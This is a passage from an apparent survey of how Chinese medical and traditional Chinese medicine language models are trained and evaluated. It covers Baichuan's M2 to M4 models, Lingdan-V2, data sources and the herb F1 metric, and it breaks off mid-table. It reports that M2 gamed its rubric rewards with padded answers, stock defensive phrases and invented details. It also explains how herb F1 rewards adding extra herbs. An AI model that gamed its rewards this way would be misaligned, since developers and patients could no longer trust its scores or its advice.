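Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used more real dialogue and human judges in *Zhongjing*. They continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Chinese version of Meta's LLaMA on about 1.1 gigabytes of medical text, including textbooks, hospital records and online consultations. They then fine-tuned it on several kinds of data, including CMtMedQA, their collection of about 70,000 dialogues from 14 medical departments.

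The patients' messages in CMtMedQA are real, but GPT-3.5 rewrote the doctors' replies in a uniform, friendly style and expanded some short single exchanges into longer dialogues. The team compared Zhongjing with another model, DoctorGLM, and concluded that distilled data leads to poor performance. That conclusion is harder to accept because Zhongjing's own training replies were partly distilled.

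Six annotators, all clinicians or medical postgraduates, then ranked the model's answers to 20,000 prompts. From each ranked pair, the reward model learned to give the better answer y_h a higher score than the worse answer y_l by minimising

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_h) − r(x, y_l))]

where x is the dialogue so far and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The annotators had nine criteria in order of priority. Accuracy and safety came first, and asking the patient for missing information came sixth. They also ranked each turn separately, so a question whose value became clear only three messages later could earn no credit for it.

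Zhongjing beat HuatuoGPT on professionalism and fluency, as rated by GPT-4, and on safety, as rated by human experts. It fell behind ChatGPT on safety. The expert rankings had mainly improved safety and made answers longer, with smaller gains in professionalism, the category that includes asking questions. In one example, a patient had had a peeling rash since a vaccination five months earlier. HuatuoGPT suggested a cause and a change of medicine without asking anything, so its training had not taught it to ask questions reliably.

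A written dialogue contains the patient's answers only to the questions the doctor asked, and better doctors or better editing would not remove this limit. If the model asks about black stools and the doctor did not, the transcript contains no answer, so the model cannot learn whether the question was worth asking.

### Baichuan-M2: simulated patients and generated criteria

A simulated patient can answer any question. The Chinese company Baichuan built its training around one in *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025), which describes a model with 32 billion parameters based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The company first continued the model's pretraining on medical, general and mathematical text in a ratio of 2:2:1. It then fine-tuned the model on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, with DeepSeek-R1 as the main source of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning began with questions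 that have a single right answer, moved on to open questions, and ended with consultations. The consultation stage works as a loop:

1. The system picks a patient script. It combines a de-identified medical record with a personality and a social background, so that a patient with little money, for example, may refuse an expensive test.
2. The model questions the simulated patient. One component writes the patient's replies in character, another checks them against the record, and a third decides when the conversation is over.
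3. The system cuts out a stretch of the dialogue, and a separate model, the rubrics generator, writes scoring criteria for the next reply.
4. The model produces several versions of that reply, and a judge model checks each one against every criterion.
5. Training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Each criterion has a weight w_i between −10 and 10, negative for things the model should not do. The judge sets a_i to 1 if the reply does what the criterion describes and to 0 otherwise. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026), on the successor model, gives the formula for the score:

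R = (Σ w_i a_i − Σ_{w_i<0} w_i) / Σ |w_i|

Under the criteria for the woman with stomach pain, a reply might earn 10 points for asking about black stools, 6 for asking about other medicines, and 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and lose 8 for recommending a drug before ruling out bleeding. A reply that asks about medicines and duration but already recommends a drug scores (6 + 4 − 8 + 8) / 28, or 0.36. A reply that asks all three questions and recommends nothing yet scores 1. If the group's average is 0.60, training pushes the first reply's probability down in proportion to 0.24 and the second's up in proportion to 0.40.

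The model learns to ask about whatever the criteria contain, so its questions depend heavily on the generator that writes them. Baichuan compared its criteria with those that medical experts chose for 100 cases and found 92.7% agreement. But GPT-4.1 judged the agreement and counted two criteria as matching if they assessed the same broad quality, so the figure does not show that the generator would have written a criterion about the black stools.

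Rewards of this kind also encourage a model to cover everything. Baichuan's answers grew long, so the company added a bonus for shorter ones that applies only once the scores are already good. Another weakness is that M2 trained on fragments of dialogue, so the reward did not cover a consultation from the first message to the final advice.

The main international test was HealthBench, in which OpenAI uses 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians to grade replies in 5,000 health conversations. On its hard subset, which includes Chinese, English and other languages, M2 scored 34.7. GPT-5 scored 46.2, and Baichuan found no other model that scored above 32. This is a strong result for a model of M2's size, though M2 had trained on a similar task, in which a language model checks replies against weighted criteria.

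Baichuan tested M2 on 57 complex cases from specialist team meetings at leading Chinese hospitals, and medical experts compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, its diagnosis in 43%, its treatment in 37% and its attention to safety in 34%. The advantage was smallest in safety, where an error would do the most harm. Baichuan attributes part of M2's advantage to following Chinese guidelines more closely. But each case came as a written file of about 3,000 characters, so the model did not have to ask for any information.

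M2 scored 90.6% on safety and ethics in *MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Baichuan's competitor Ant Group. That is unusually high for a small model. Kimi-K2-Instruct, the best model overall, scored 87.8% on understanding medical records but only 61.3% on services for patients, such as explaining a report or choosing a hospital department. Even the service tasks are multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how well a model questions a patient.

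### Baichuan-M3 and M4: scoring the whole consultation

*Baichuan-M3* reports that the model's predecessor, M2, had learned to raise its score with long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details, because the scoring criteria were based only on the question and were therefore predictable. For M3, Baichuan looked for faults in high-scoring answers, added criteria to penalize those faults after human experts had approved the criteria, and dropped each criterion once the model met it consistently.

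The company also split the consultation into four stages: questioning, a list of possible diagnoses, tests, and the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a case moves on to the next stage of training only if the previous one was good enough. Within the questioning stage, M3's method gives credit or blame to each exchange j:

A_j = (γ_j R − μ) / σ

R is the score of the whole dialogue, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of several attempts at the same case. The factor γ_j is 1 for a faultless exchange, about 0.9 for stiff phrasing and about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repeating a question. If R is 0.8, μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.2, a faultless exchange gets (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.2 = +1.0, and one that repeats a question gets (0.08 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −2.6, so the model can learn to drop the repeated question and keep the rest.

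Baichuan tested M3 on ScanBench, its own set of 303 cases from 12 departments. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 facts to obtain from a simulated patient. M3 scored 74.9 on questioning, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5, and physicians from top-grade hospitals scored more than 20 points below M3. On recognising danger signs, M3 scored 75.8 and the physicians 40.1.

These scores depend on covering the checklist, and Baichuan itself labels nearly half of the items supplementary, so a higher score does not mean that M3 questions patients better than a physician does. A physician who asks eight well-chosen questions and reaches the right diagnosis would score badly. M3 had also trained with similar patients and criteria, while the physicians had not. Its lead over them in final diagnosis, where it scored 74.4, is harder to dismiss, although these cases were also simulated.

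On the full HealthBench, M3 scored 65.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3. Baichuan calls M3's score of 44.4 on the hard subset a record, but its earlier report on M2 listed GPT-5 at 46.2. Baichuan may have used different settings in the two reports.

*Baichuan-M4* (Baichuan AI and THUBPM Group, 2026) extends the training to follow-up visits. The model trains first on initial consultations, then on cases with earlier records and dialogue summaries, where it must work out what has changed. It earns a reward for a shorter consultation only if the consultation's medical quality passes a threshold, since it could otherwise gain reward by skipping questions. On Baichuan's test of memory in long consultations, M4 scored 86.9, GPT-5.5 81.7 and M3 65.8. On the hard part of HealthBench, M4 scored 15.9 points higher than GPT-5.5.

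Baichuan calls M4 "clinical-grade", meaning ready for use under a physician's supervision. Although M4 was trained specifically to recognise danger signs, the company warns that it may still miss urgent conditions or give them too little priority, and that nobody should rely on it alone for emergency triage.

### Simulated patients and real outpatients

All of this training helps real patients only to the extent that the simulated patients behave like them. Baichuan's researchers had some evidence about how real patients behave from the start. Liu, Tu and colleagues drew patterns of behaviour from real Chinese online consultations, combined them with Chinese medical records, and used GPT-4o to write 1,000 dialogues for training a patient simulator. They noted that real patients begin with what worries them most, ask their own questions, and may lose interest if the doctor repeats a question.

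Their simulator contradicted the medical record in 0.31% of its turns, compared with 3.71% for an earlier simulator that relied on instructions to GPT-4. It scored 87 out of 100 for human-like behaviour, and the earlier one scored 31. GPT-4o gave these scores, and human reviewers agreed with about 91% of a sample of its ratings of human-like behaviour. This is decent evidence that the simulator sounds like a person, but the scores do not measure whether it reveals and withholds the same facts as a Chinese outpatient would.

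In developing M3, Baichuan found that simulated patients who took the initiative disrupted the consultation and made the results hard to reproduce, so it switched to passive patients, who only answer questions. A quarter of the training dialogues start mid-consultation, just after the patient has asked something, often out of anxiety, but the patient is passive from then on. The simulated patients therefore mostly lack the initiative that Liu, Tu and colleagues saw in real patients. This may also have lowered the physicians' scores on ScanBench if they are used to patients who volunteer information.

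Real patients also often describe their symptoms imprecisely and leave out important details unless someone asks, according to research cited in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026). Earlier simulators vary a patient's personality, language skills or memory, but seldom how specifically the patient describes symptoms. If a simulated patient reports "burning pain in the upper abdomen, worse when fasting", the doctor doesn't need to ask where the pain is, what it feels like or what makes it worse.

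Medical records may make the task too easy, because a physician usually completes them after the tests are back and may leave out complaints that turned out not to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested this with records from one American hospital. The diagnosis was markedly easier for models to reach from the written case description than from the structured information available when the patient arrived. By contrast, giving the simulator the diagnosis made its test results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The study does not show how much of the case description's advantage comes from hindsight, because some of it may come from history that a good doctor could have obtained at the bedside. Baichuan's simulators also start from medical records, so they could have the same problem.

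The mix of patients also matters. General practice accounts for 111 of ScanBench's 303 cases (37%), less than primary care's share of Chinese visits. A model trained mostly on records from large hospitals might order too many tests in a village clinic, where the best advice for a mild complaint is often to wait a few days. Only trials with real patients can show how often this happens.

For TCM, simulated patients of this kind have a more basic gap, because biomedical records often lack answers that a TCM physician needs, such as whether stomach pain varies with the patient's mood. None of ScanBench's 12 departments is a TCM department. If the record does not mention mood, the simulated patient must either invent an answer or deny the symptom. In both cases, the model may learn not to ask about mood, although the answer helps to distinguish liver-*qi* stagnation from spleen deficiency.

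## Local training data: hospital records, classical texts and synthetic cases

Developers of TCM models rely heavily on hospital records because few other sources describe one patient's symptoms, tongue, pulse and herbs together. The notes on a patient with stomach pain, for example, may also mention that the pain varies with her mood. Developers add classical texts, textbooks, online consultations and cases written by stronger models. Each source has its own errors, and a model can learn them as easily as it learns correct medical information.

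Hua and colleagues built Lingdan-V2, a family of TCM models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, by continuing the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 16.62 billion tokens. It is a useful example because they published the proportions of the training data.

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records, in order of time | 10.42 | 62.7% |
| Public general and medical data | 3.65 | 22.0% |
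| Data derived from benchmarks | 0.72 | 4.3% |
| Clinical diagnosis and physician-assistance data | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| Examples of picking out medical terms | 0.44 | 2.7% |
| Training data of the earlier Lingdan model | 0.32 | 1.9% |
| Classical texts with modern translations | 0.29 | 1.75% |
| Questions on linked medical facts and patent medicines | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Modern TCM books | 0.09 | 0.6% |

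The patient records contain 27 times as much text as the classical texts and modern books combined. Because the pretraining loss weights every token equally, the model mostly learns to continue hospital records.

### One hospital record, from database to training text

In an invented record, a 58-year-old woman with chronic gastritis has stomach pain that worsens after she eats cold food. The physician notes a pale tongue and a deep, weak pulse, diagnoses a deficiency of spleen *yang* (the body's warming side), and prescribes aconite, dried ginger and three other herbs.

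One hospital keeps all the findings in one block of text, while another has separate fields for the tongue and pulse. Hua and colleagues mapped different hospitals' formats to a common one, standardised the names of drugs and diagnoses, and put each patient's notes, laboratory results and treatments in chronological order.

They also removed or masked anything that could identify the patient. Without a patient number, it is unclear which visits belong to the same patient, and Chen and colleagues had to guess this for 124,593 outpatient records. If the case history was longer than 20 characters, they assigned two records to the same patient when the sex and the first 100 characters of the history matched. A woman whose physician reworded her history at the second visit was therefore counted as two patients. For shorter histories they used only the sex and the estimated year of birth, which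 can distinguish roughly 200 patients at most. Two women of the same age could be counted as one, and the model would then learn to explain the difference between their prescriptions as a change in one patient's treatment.

The next step is to standardize the herb names. The physician in the example wrote the aconite as Hei Shun Pian, a black, sliced preparation, while a colleague might write Fu Zi, the standard name. Unless someone maps both to one name, the model has to learn the same drug twice, and a program that looks for forbidden pairs under "Fu Zi" will miss any that use Hei Shun Pian. Chen and colleagues looked up each name in a list of standard names and aliases. If that failed, they removed any of 18 common prefixes for the method of preparation, such as *chao* (dry-fried), and tried again. They reviewed the rest by hand and mapped 95.76% of the names overall.

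Stripping the prefixes loses information. Physicians use raw and honey-fried liquorice for different purposes, and proper preparation makes aconite much less toxic. If the list has no separate entry for prepared aconite, a safer prescription and a dangerous one look the same in the training data.

Syndromes are harder to standardise than herbs. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,595 syndromes in some 13,000 cases, while the World Health Organization's classification of diseases has 216 categories for them.

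To find duplicates, Hua and colleagues used MinHash, which compares documents by short fingerprints. It cuts each document into overlapping strings and gives every string a random number h. For two documents with the sets of strings A and B, the chance that the lowest number is the same in both is

P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Repeating this with many random numberings gives an estimate of how much text the documents share. The method works well for a note a hospital has exported twice. But notes from a second visit may repeat those from the first almost word for word, with one herb removed, and a strict threshold would delete the change a model needs to learn from. Joining a patient's visits into one document first, as Hua and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

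An expert can correct an impossible dose or an implausible syndrome, but only in a small part of the data. At 500 tokens a minute, one physician would need more than 170 working years to read Lingdan-V2's patient records once. Programs have to screen the rest of the data, and they detect odd formatting more easily than medical errors.

### Classical texts

Much of TCM theory and many formulas come from classical texts. Li and colleagues describe a database, *Zhonghua Yidian*, that covers about 5,000 of these texts. Many exist in several editions, so duplicates are a problem here too. *LingShu* (Hua, Shu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,541 classical texts to build a database of linked medical facts, and left out duplicate editions and badly scanned text.

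A scan is only a picture until a program turns it into characters. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Chinese Ancient Documents*, tested how well general models do this on about 3,000 pages from around 100 old books, some of them medical. They measured the character error rate,

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the model replaced, left out and added, and N is the number on the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 32%, and GPT-4o had 75%, although 97% of the pages were in regular script, the clearest kind. Handwritten case notes are probably worse, because running and cursive script simplify the characters and join their strokes, as *Chronicles-OCR* (2026) describes.

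These rates overstate the errors in a finished corpus. Old books run in vertical columns from right to left, often with small notes between the lines, and a model that reads the columns in the wrong order gets a high error rate even if it recognises every character. Newer models are probably better, and scholars proofread at least the important works. Even so, a single wrong character can matter. The Chinese numerals for one, two and three are written with one, two and three horizontal strokes, so a faded stroke can turn two measures of aconite into one. This error is hard to notice because the sentence still makes sense.

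Even when the characters are correct, an old text can be misread. Most old texts have no punctuation, so the reader has to decide where a sentence ends, and many words have several meanings. In the *Treatise on Cold Damage*, *shanghan* means feverish illness that physicians attributed to cold, but in modern Chinese it means typhoid. Units have also changed. The *Treatise*'s Banxia Xiexin decoction contains three *liang* of ginseng. By common estimates a *liang* then weighed about 15 g, but modern textbooks usually convert it to 3 g, so the same dose can be read as 45 g or 9 g.

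The books also classify illness differently. In *Integrating knowledge graphs with ancient Chinese medicine classics*, Xiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) contrast the treatise, which sorts illness by six meridians, with a later work on warm diseases that uses four levels, from the body's defences down to the blood. A model trained on both may mix the two systems if the texts aren't labelled by school.

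Lingdan-V2's corpus pairs its classical texts with modern Chinese translations, which help with the vocabulary but can add errors. Yu and colleagues had models translate the scanned pages and used GPT-4o to score the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.7 out of 10. Misread characters explain some of the lost points, but translations of this quality would need heavy correction before anyone trained a model on them.

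### Textbooks, the pharmacopoeia and online consultations

Textbooks and the national pharmacopoeia contain information missing from the classical texts, such as standard herb names and doses in grams. *Improving TCM question answering through tree-organized self-reflective retrieval with LLMs* describes how researchers prepared 33 state-compiled textbooks for retrieval. They scanned the books, split them at headings and paragraphs into passages of 200–300 words, and generated a summary of each passage for experts to review. Training text needs similar preparation, because a split in the wrong place can separate a formula from the warning that follows it.

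Turning a book into short facts can also drop the conditions under which they hold. In TCM, aconite treats stomach pain caused by cold, so "aconite treats stomach pain" is bad advice without that condition. *LingShu* therefore includes the condition as a fourth element in 22.29 million of its 39.47 million relations.

A typical textbook case has one syndrome with all its classic signs, whereas real patients often have several syndromes at once. Many package inserts for Chinese patent medicines state only that the adverse reactions are "not yet clear", and a model could easily turn this into advice that there are none.

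Online consultations contain patients' own words, which hospital records mostly lack. The largest collection that Li and colleagues list, Huatuo-26M, has 26 million questions and answers from consultation sites, encyclopaedias and medical databases. Doctors consulting online could not feel the patient's pulse, and they seldom learned whether their advice had worked. The developers of HuatuoGPT and Zhongjing had a language model rewrite the doctors' short replies, but this did not supply the missing examination findings.

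### Cases written by stronger models

Some developers replace the doctors' answers altogether. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 142,000 real questions from Huatuo-26M. They also had ChatGPT turn more than 5 million Chinese and English medical documents into questions and answers in Chinese, and instructed it not to reveal that it was relying on a reference text. The resulting data is uniform and plentiful, but material based on American practice appears in fluent Chinese with nothing to show its origin.

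Stronger models also supply the reasoning that records leave out. The record of the woman with gastritis contains the findings, the syndrome and the herbs, but not why the physician chose each herb. Hua and colleagues used about 240,000 samples of TCM reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues, who had the outpatient records, also used DeepSeek-R1. TCM practitioners checked and corrected its drafts, which left 42,090 cases. The explanations may be sound, but they may differ from the physician's own reasoning.

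A small experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how far a teacher model's faults carry over to the model it trains. They had DeepSeek-R1 explain 500 cases and trained Mistral-7B on two versions of the explanations, one with free-form drafts and one with expert-verified drafts that followed the fixed order from syndrome to safety check. Two licensed practitioners read a sample of 100 outputs. The share that contradicted themselves, for instance by giving cooling herbs for a cold syndrome, was 23% after training on the free-form drafts and 11% after training on the verified ones.

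The two versions differed in both format and checking, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But both used the same teacher model and the same cases, so it is fairly clear that the quality of the explanations affected the student model. A student model can also pick up its teacher's habits. One version of HuatuoGPT, for example, picked up ChatGPT's tendency to avoid giving a diagnosis.

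Simple rules can catch some errors before they enter the training data. When Chen and colleagues collected examples of safe prescriptions written with a model's help, they discarded 2,101 that broke their safety rules, about one for every 18 they kept. Errors of reasoning are harder to find, partly because the test may contain the same errors. The reasoning score in this study measures how closely a student model's explanation resembles the one based on DeepSeek-R1. A student model can therefore score well by repeating a DeepSeek-R1 mistake that the reviewers missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also loses points if it reaches a sound diagnosis by another route.

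### Benchmark data in the training corpus

Lingdan-V2's corpus contains 0.72 billion tokens of benchmark-derived data, nearly twice as many as its classical texts and modern TCM books combined. Hua and colleagues trained the model on several public collections of exam questions, including CMExam and a set of TCM exams. They tested it on LingLan, whose licensing questions come from the national TCM exams of 2000 to 2016. According to *LingLanMedBench*, these licensing questions were the only LingLan questions already on the public internet. If the training collections include the same questions, the model may have seen the answers. Hua and colleagues removed duplicates from the training data but do not describe checking it for overlap with the test.

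The effect on the licensing score is uncertain. Lingdan-V2's largest model scored 91.7%, below the 95.5% of DeepSeek-V3.1, which may also have been trained on the exams. Lingdan-V2 has a less obvious advantage on the rest of the benchmark. Its developers wrote many of the questions from their own database of medical facts and from patent medicine inserts, and they trained the model on text from the same kinds of source. On single-choice questions about patent medicines, Lingdan-V2 scored 78.1%, compared with 74.3% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training on similar sources could produce this lead even if no questions leaked, so the lead is weak evidence that Lingdan-V2 would also do better on another group's questions.

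### Data law and private records

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes health information as sensitive. A hospital or developer may process it only for a specific purpose and when truly necessary. They must protect it strictly and assess the risks to patients beforehand. If the legal ground is consent, the patient must consent to this use separately. Other grounds include a legal duty or a public health emergency, but the law has no general exemption for research.

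The law does not cover anonymised data, but data count as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. If someone could still identify the person using additional information, the data are only de-identified and the law still applies. A record without a name can easily be in this group, because a neighbour might recognise a woman from her age, her hospital and a long history of unusual illnesses.

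China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers who offer a model to the public to use lawfully obtained training data and to have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in it. Sending health records abroad requires further steps, such as a security assessment or a standard contract, so a Chinese hospital cannot simply have an American company's model rewrite its patient notes.

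One way to protect patient privacy is federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model's parameters. The records stay at the hospital, but the model could still reveal patient information because language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text.

Hua and colleagues offer their models for download but keep private the clinical records and the 4,348 stomach cases on which they tested the prescriptions. Li and colleagues found in July 2026 that 14 of 24 models used for TCM had published weights. Other researchers can use published weights to test a model on new patients, but they need the records to repeat the training, check whether the training data included test cases, or trace an odd recommendation to one hospital's habits.

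### Who is missing

Li and colleagues report that 92% of tertiary TCM hospitals have electronic record systems, so these hospitals are the easiest source of data. But only about half of TCM visits in 2024 were to TCM hospitals of any grade. Hua and colleagues do not break down their records by region or hospital type. Chen and colleagues took their records from particular outpatient departments and say they have not tested their models in other regions or traditions.

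In traditional Chinese medicine, a physician's school can determine the prescription. Physicians of the Fire Spirit school, which began in Sichuan, use aconite often and in large doses, while those of the warm-disease school tend to prefer light, cooling herbs. A model trained mostly on one school's records will default to that school's doses. Training on both without labelling the school may produce a compromise that neither would prescribe. Xiang and colleagues point out that masters still pass much of their knowledge to apprentices in private, so some of it is not in any corpus.

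The reasoning data also leaves out patients who did not return. When Chen and colleagues linked the records, they found only one visit for 14,978 of about 33,000 patients, though some of these may be returning patients whom the matching missed. All of them were excluded, so even the explanations of first visits come only from patients who came back. The researchers also kept a follow-up visit only if 30% to 90% of all the herbs in the old and new prescriptions appeared in both. This removed 71% of the follow-ups, including those where the physician changed nothing or started again. The filter removes many wrongly linked patients, but it also leaves only partial adjustments in the follow-up training data.

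A hospital record that ends with a prescription does not show whether the patient stopped coming because they were cured, because the herbs did not help, or because the herbs made them ill. For example, a woman prescribed aconite for gastritis might develop numbness in her mouth, an early sign of poisoning, and go to another hospital. Her record at the first hospital would look the same as if her stomach had stopped hurting.

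## Training a model to write herbal prescriptions

Hospital records seldom show whether the herbs helped, so developers mostly train and test prescription models on agreement with the physician who wrote the record. By this measure, writing a prescription is much harder than recognising one. On the LingLan benchmark, Hua and colleagues found that models recall and recognise TCM knowledge more reliably than they combine it into a prescription. In their later tests for Lingdan-V2, DeepSeek-V3.1 recognised the right prescription in 90.0% of cases, but its own prescriptions scored 32.1 out of 100 for overlap with the reference herbs.

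### Herb F1

The usual measure of this overlap is herb F1. If the model proposes n_pred herbs, the reference prescription contains n_ref herbs, and m herbs appear in both, then

F1 = 2m / (n_pred + n_ref)

Suppose a model proposes 12 herbs for a patient with spleen-*qi* deficiency, a physician chose 10, and 6 herbs are on both lists. Half of the model's herbs match (a precision of 6/12), and they include 60% of the physician's herbs (a recall of 6/10). The F1 score, which always lies between precision and recall, is (2 × 6)/(12 + 10), or 0.55, which some benchmarks print as 55. A model that listed every herb in the pharmacopoeia would have perfect recall but an F1 close to zero, because very few of its herbs would match.

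The score weights every herb equally, so missing the sovereign herb lowers the score no more than missing the liquorice that harmonises the formula. Codonopsis in place of ginseng counts as a complete miss, although physicians often substitute one for the other. Doses don't affect the score. If the model adds a thirteenth herb that the physician did not use, the score drops from 0.55 to 0.52, whether the herb is harmless or breaks the incompatibility rules.

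When matches are rare, the formula also favours long prescriptions. Adding a herb that has a probability p of being in the reference raises the expected score if

2(m + p) / (n_pred + n_ref + 1) > 2m / (n_pred + n_ref)

which simplifies to p > F1/2. At a score of 0.37, the best on LingLan, an extra herb needs only a 19% chance of matching. Training a model to maximise herb F1 therefore encourages it to add common herbs, such as liquorice and poria, even where the case gives little reason for them.

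### Instructions and retrieved documents

The lightest way to adapt a model is to write instructions for it. *BenCao* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ChatGPT, leaving its parameters unchanged. The instructions tell the model to act as a senior TCM physician and to consult particular uploaded files for each kind of question, such as an atlas of tongue diagnosis for questions about the tongue. The files cover more than 1,000 classical and modern texts. Three licensed physicians criticised the model's answers in plain language, and the team used their comments to refine its behaviour.

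When a user describes a mild complaint, BenCao asks a few questions at a time. It stops when it has covered more than 80% of the core diagnostic factors, when two rounds of questions have added little, or when the user declines to say more. It then gives advice on diet and daily habits. BenCao is not a prescribing model, because its instructions forbid it to diagnose or to recommend a herbal formula. It does show that a developer can use instructions to set a model's role, the order of its questions, the format of its answers and the limits on its advice.

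Instructions cannot give a model a physician's experience with thousands of patients, and a model can still write a formula that its instructions forbid. The effect of instructions is also hard to measure. BenCao identified 82.2% of herbs in a recognition test, compared with 77.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had the uploaded texts and connections to a TCM database and a tongue-image classifier in addition to its instructions.

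Retrieval adds information that the model lacks or remembers badly. The developer splits the documents into passages and uses a separate model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system does the same with the question q and computes the similarity to each passage d:

sim(d, q) = (d · q) / (‖d‖ ‖q‖)

It then adds the most similar passages to the prompt. *MMIR-TCM* (2026) distinguishes TCM case records, which contain what physicians prescribed for similar patients, from classical texts, which contain principles. Clinical guidelines can add contraindications, which a collection of past prescriptions may lack.

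Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, instead of separate passages. *OpenTCM* (2025) built one from 68 old gynaecology books containing 3.73 million characters, and a general model uses it without fine-tuning. The links help when the answer depends on several facts, such as which syndrome a symptom suggests and which formula treats that syndrome.

Retrieval works best for facts that can be looked up. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on a Chinese drug's name when they identify its ingredients. To correct this, the researchers added the ten most relevant entries from the Chinese pharmacopoeia to the prompt.

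Choosing a herbal formula requires judgement that retrieval does not improve. A search for "stomach pain, poor appetite, bloating" will return formulas for several syndromes, because the syndromes share these symptoms, and the model still has to decide which formula fits.

### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can teach habits that nobody has written down, such as which herbs a group of physicians combines and at what doses.

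Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets developers fine-tune a model with fairly modest computing resources. It keeps each large parameter matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side of A and B is 32, the developer trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method to train models with up to 27 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

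One weakness of fine-tuning for prescriptions is that it trains the model to imitate text, while a prescription is a set of herbs whose order matters little. The loss compares the model's output with the physician's one token at a time. If the physician listed codonopsis first and poria third, the loss penalizes the model for putting poria first, even if it would have named all the same herbs.

The other weakness is that training on one skill can damage another. *DongYuan* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to combine TCM and Western diagnosis of digestive disorders. The model's diagnostic score rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but its score for questioning patients fell from 0.57 to 0.47, even though the training data included consultations. The researchers suspect that the new training partly overwrote the original model's general conversational habits.

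They repaired this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a good answer y_w and a bad answer y_l to the same prompt x. It minimises

L = −E[log σ(β (log π(y_w|x)/π_0(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_0(y_l|x)))]

where π is the model in training, π_0 is the model before this stage, and β (here 0.1) controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Zhongjing's training also used ranked pairs, but DPO needs no separate reward model.

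Li, Li and colleagues used 12,800 pairs of good and bad answers for direct preference optimization (DPO). Experts checked good answers from the fine-tuned model and made the bad ones by introducing errors, such as leaving out a piece of evidence. After DPO, the model scored 0.75 on diagnosis and 0.61 on questioning, both higher than the original model. Qwen3-32B judged the written diagnoses and had also drafted part of the training data, so the diagnostic gains may partly reflect its biases.

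Continued pretraining takes even more computation, because the model trains on billions of tokens instead of thousands of examples. The model can learn vocabulary and the usual course of an illness over several visits from patient records, but it still needs fine-tuning to answer questions well.

### Lingdan-V2, stage by stage

Hua and colleagues put Lingdan-V2 through all three kinds of training, updating every parameter rather than using LoRA. They continued Qwen3's pretraining, mostly on patient records, then fine-tuned the three models on 7.73 million examples. About 6.9 million of these were direct answers to questions of many kinds. The rest included 263,000 synthesised physician cases and worked reasoning from stronger models. Some of that reasoning was unrelated to medicine and was included to preserve Qwen3's general abilities.

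The last stage was reinforcement learning on prescriptions alone. For each case, the model writes eight answers, and a program matches the herbs in each one to the reference, allowing for synonyms. The reward is

r = 0.9 r_pres + 0.1 r_format + 0.1 r_length

The first term, r_pres = 2m/(n_pred + n_ref), is the herb F1. The format term is 1 if the answer separates its reasoning from the prescription correctly and the program can read the prescription, and 0 otherwise. The length term is a penalty that is zero up to 2,944 tokens and falls to −1 at 3,072, so the highest possible reward is 1.0. The answer with 6 shared herbs gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.545 + 0.1 = 0.59 if its format and length are fine.

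As in Baichuan-M3's training, each answer is scored by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. Suppose the eight rewards are 0.59, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.31. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The best answer scores (0.59 − 0.45) / 0.09 = +1.6, so training makes it more likely. The worst scores −1.6 and becomes less likely, while the two at 0.45 score zero. An answer with a reward of 0.59 would get a negative score if the other seven had done better. Scoring answers relative to their group suits prescriptions because some cases are much harder to match than others.

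If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the system draws a new group, up to five times. The system also limits how far one update can move the model. Training stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 25% and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by 20%. Hua and colleagues left out the penalty that HuatuoGPT's developers used to keep their model close to its earlier behaviour.

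Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Group Relative Policy Optimization to Advance Large Language Models*, used the same method with a simpler reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Ladder-base, is rewarded mainly for answering exam-style questions correctly. Nearly right answers get no partial credit, so the model learns very little from a question when all its sampled answers are wrong. Under herb F1, a prescription with four matching herbs scores higher than one with three, even if neither is fully correct.

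Ladder-base, a small trained model, averaged 78.2% across seven TCM subjects, compared with 72.4% for BenCao, which is ChatGPT with added instructions and documents. But Ladder-base was trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on other questions from it, which probably explains part of its lead.

### What the reinforcement learning improved

On LingLan, nearly all of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain in herb F1 came from reinforcement learning.

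| Parameters | Original Qwen3 | After continued pretraining and fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
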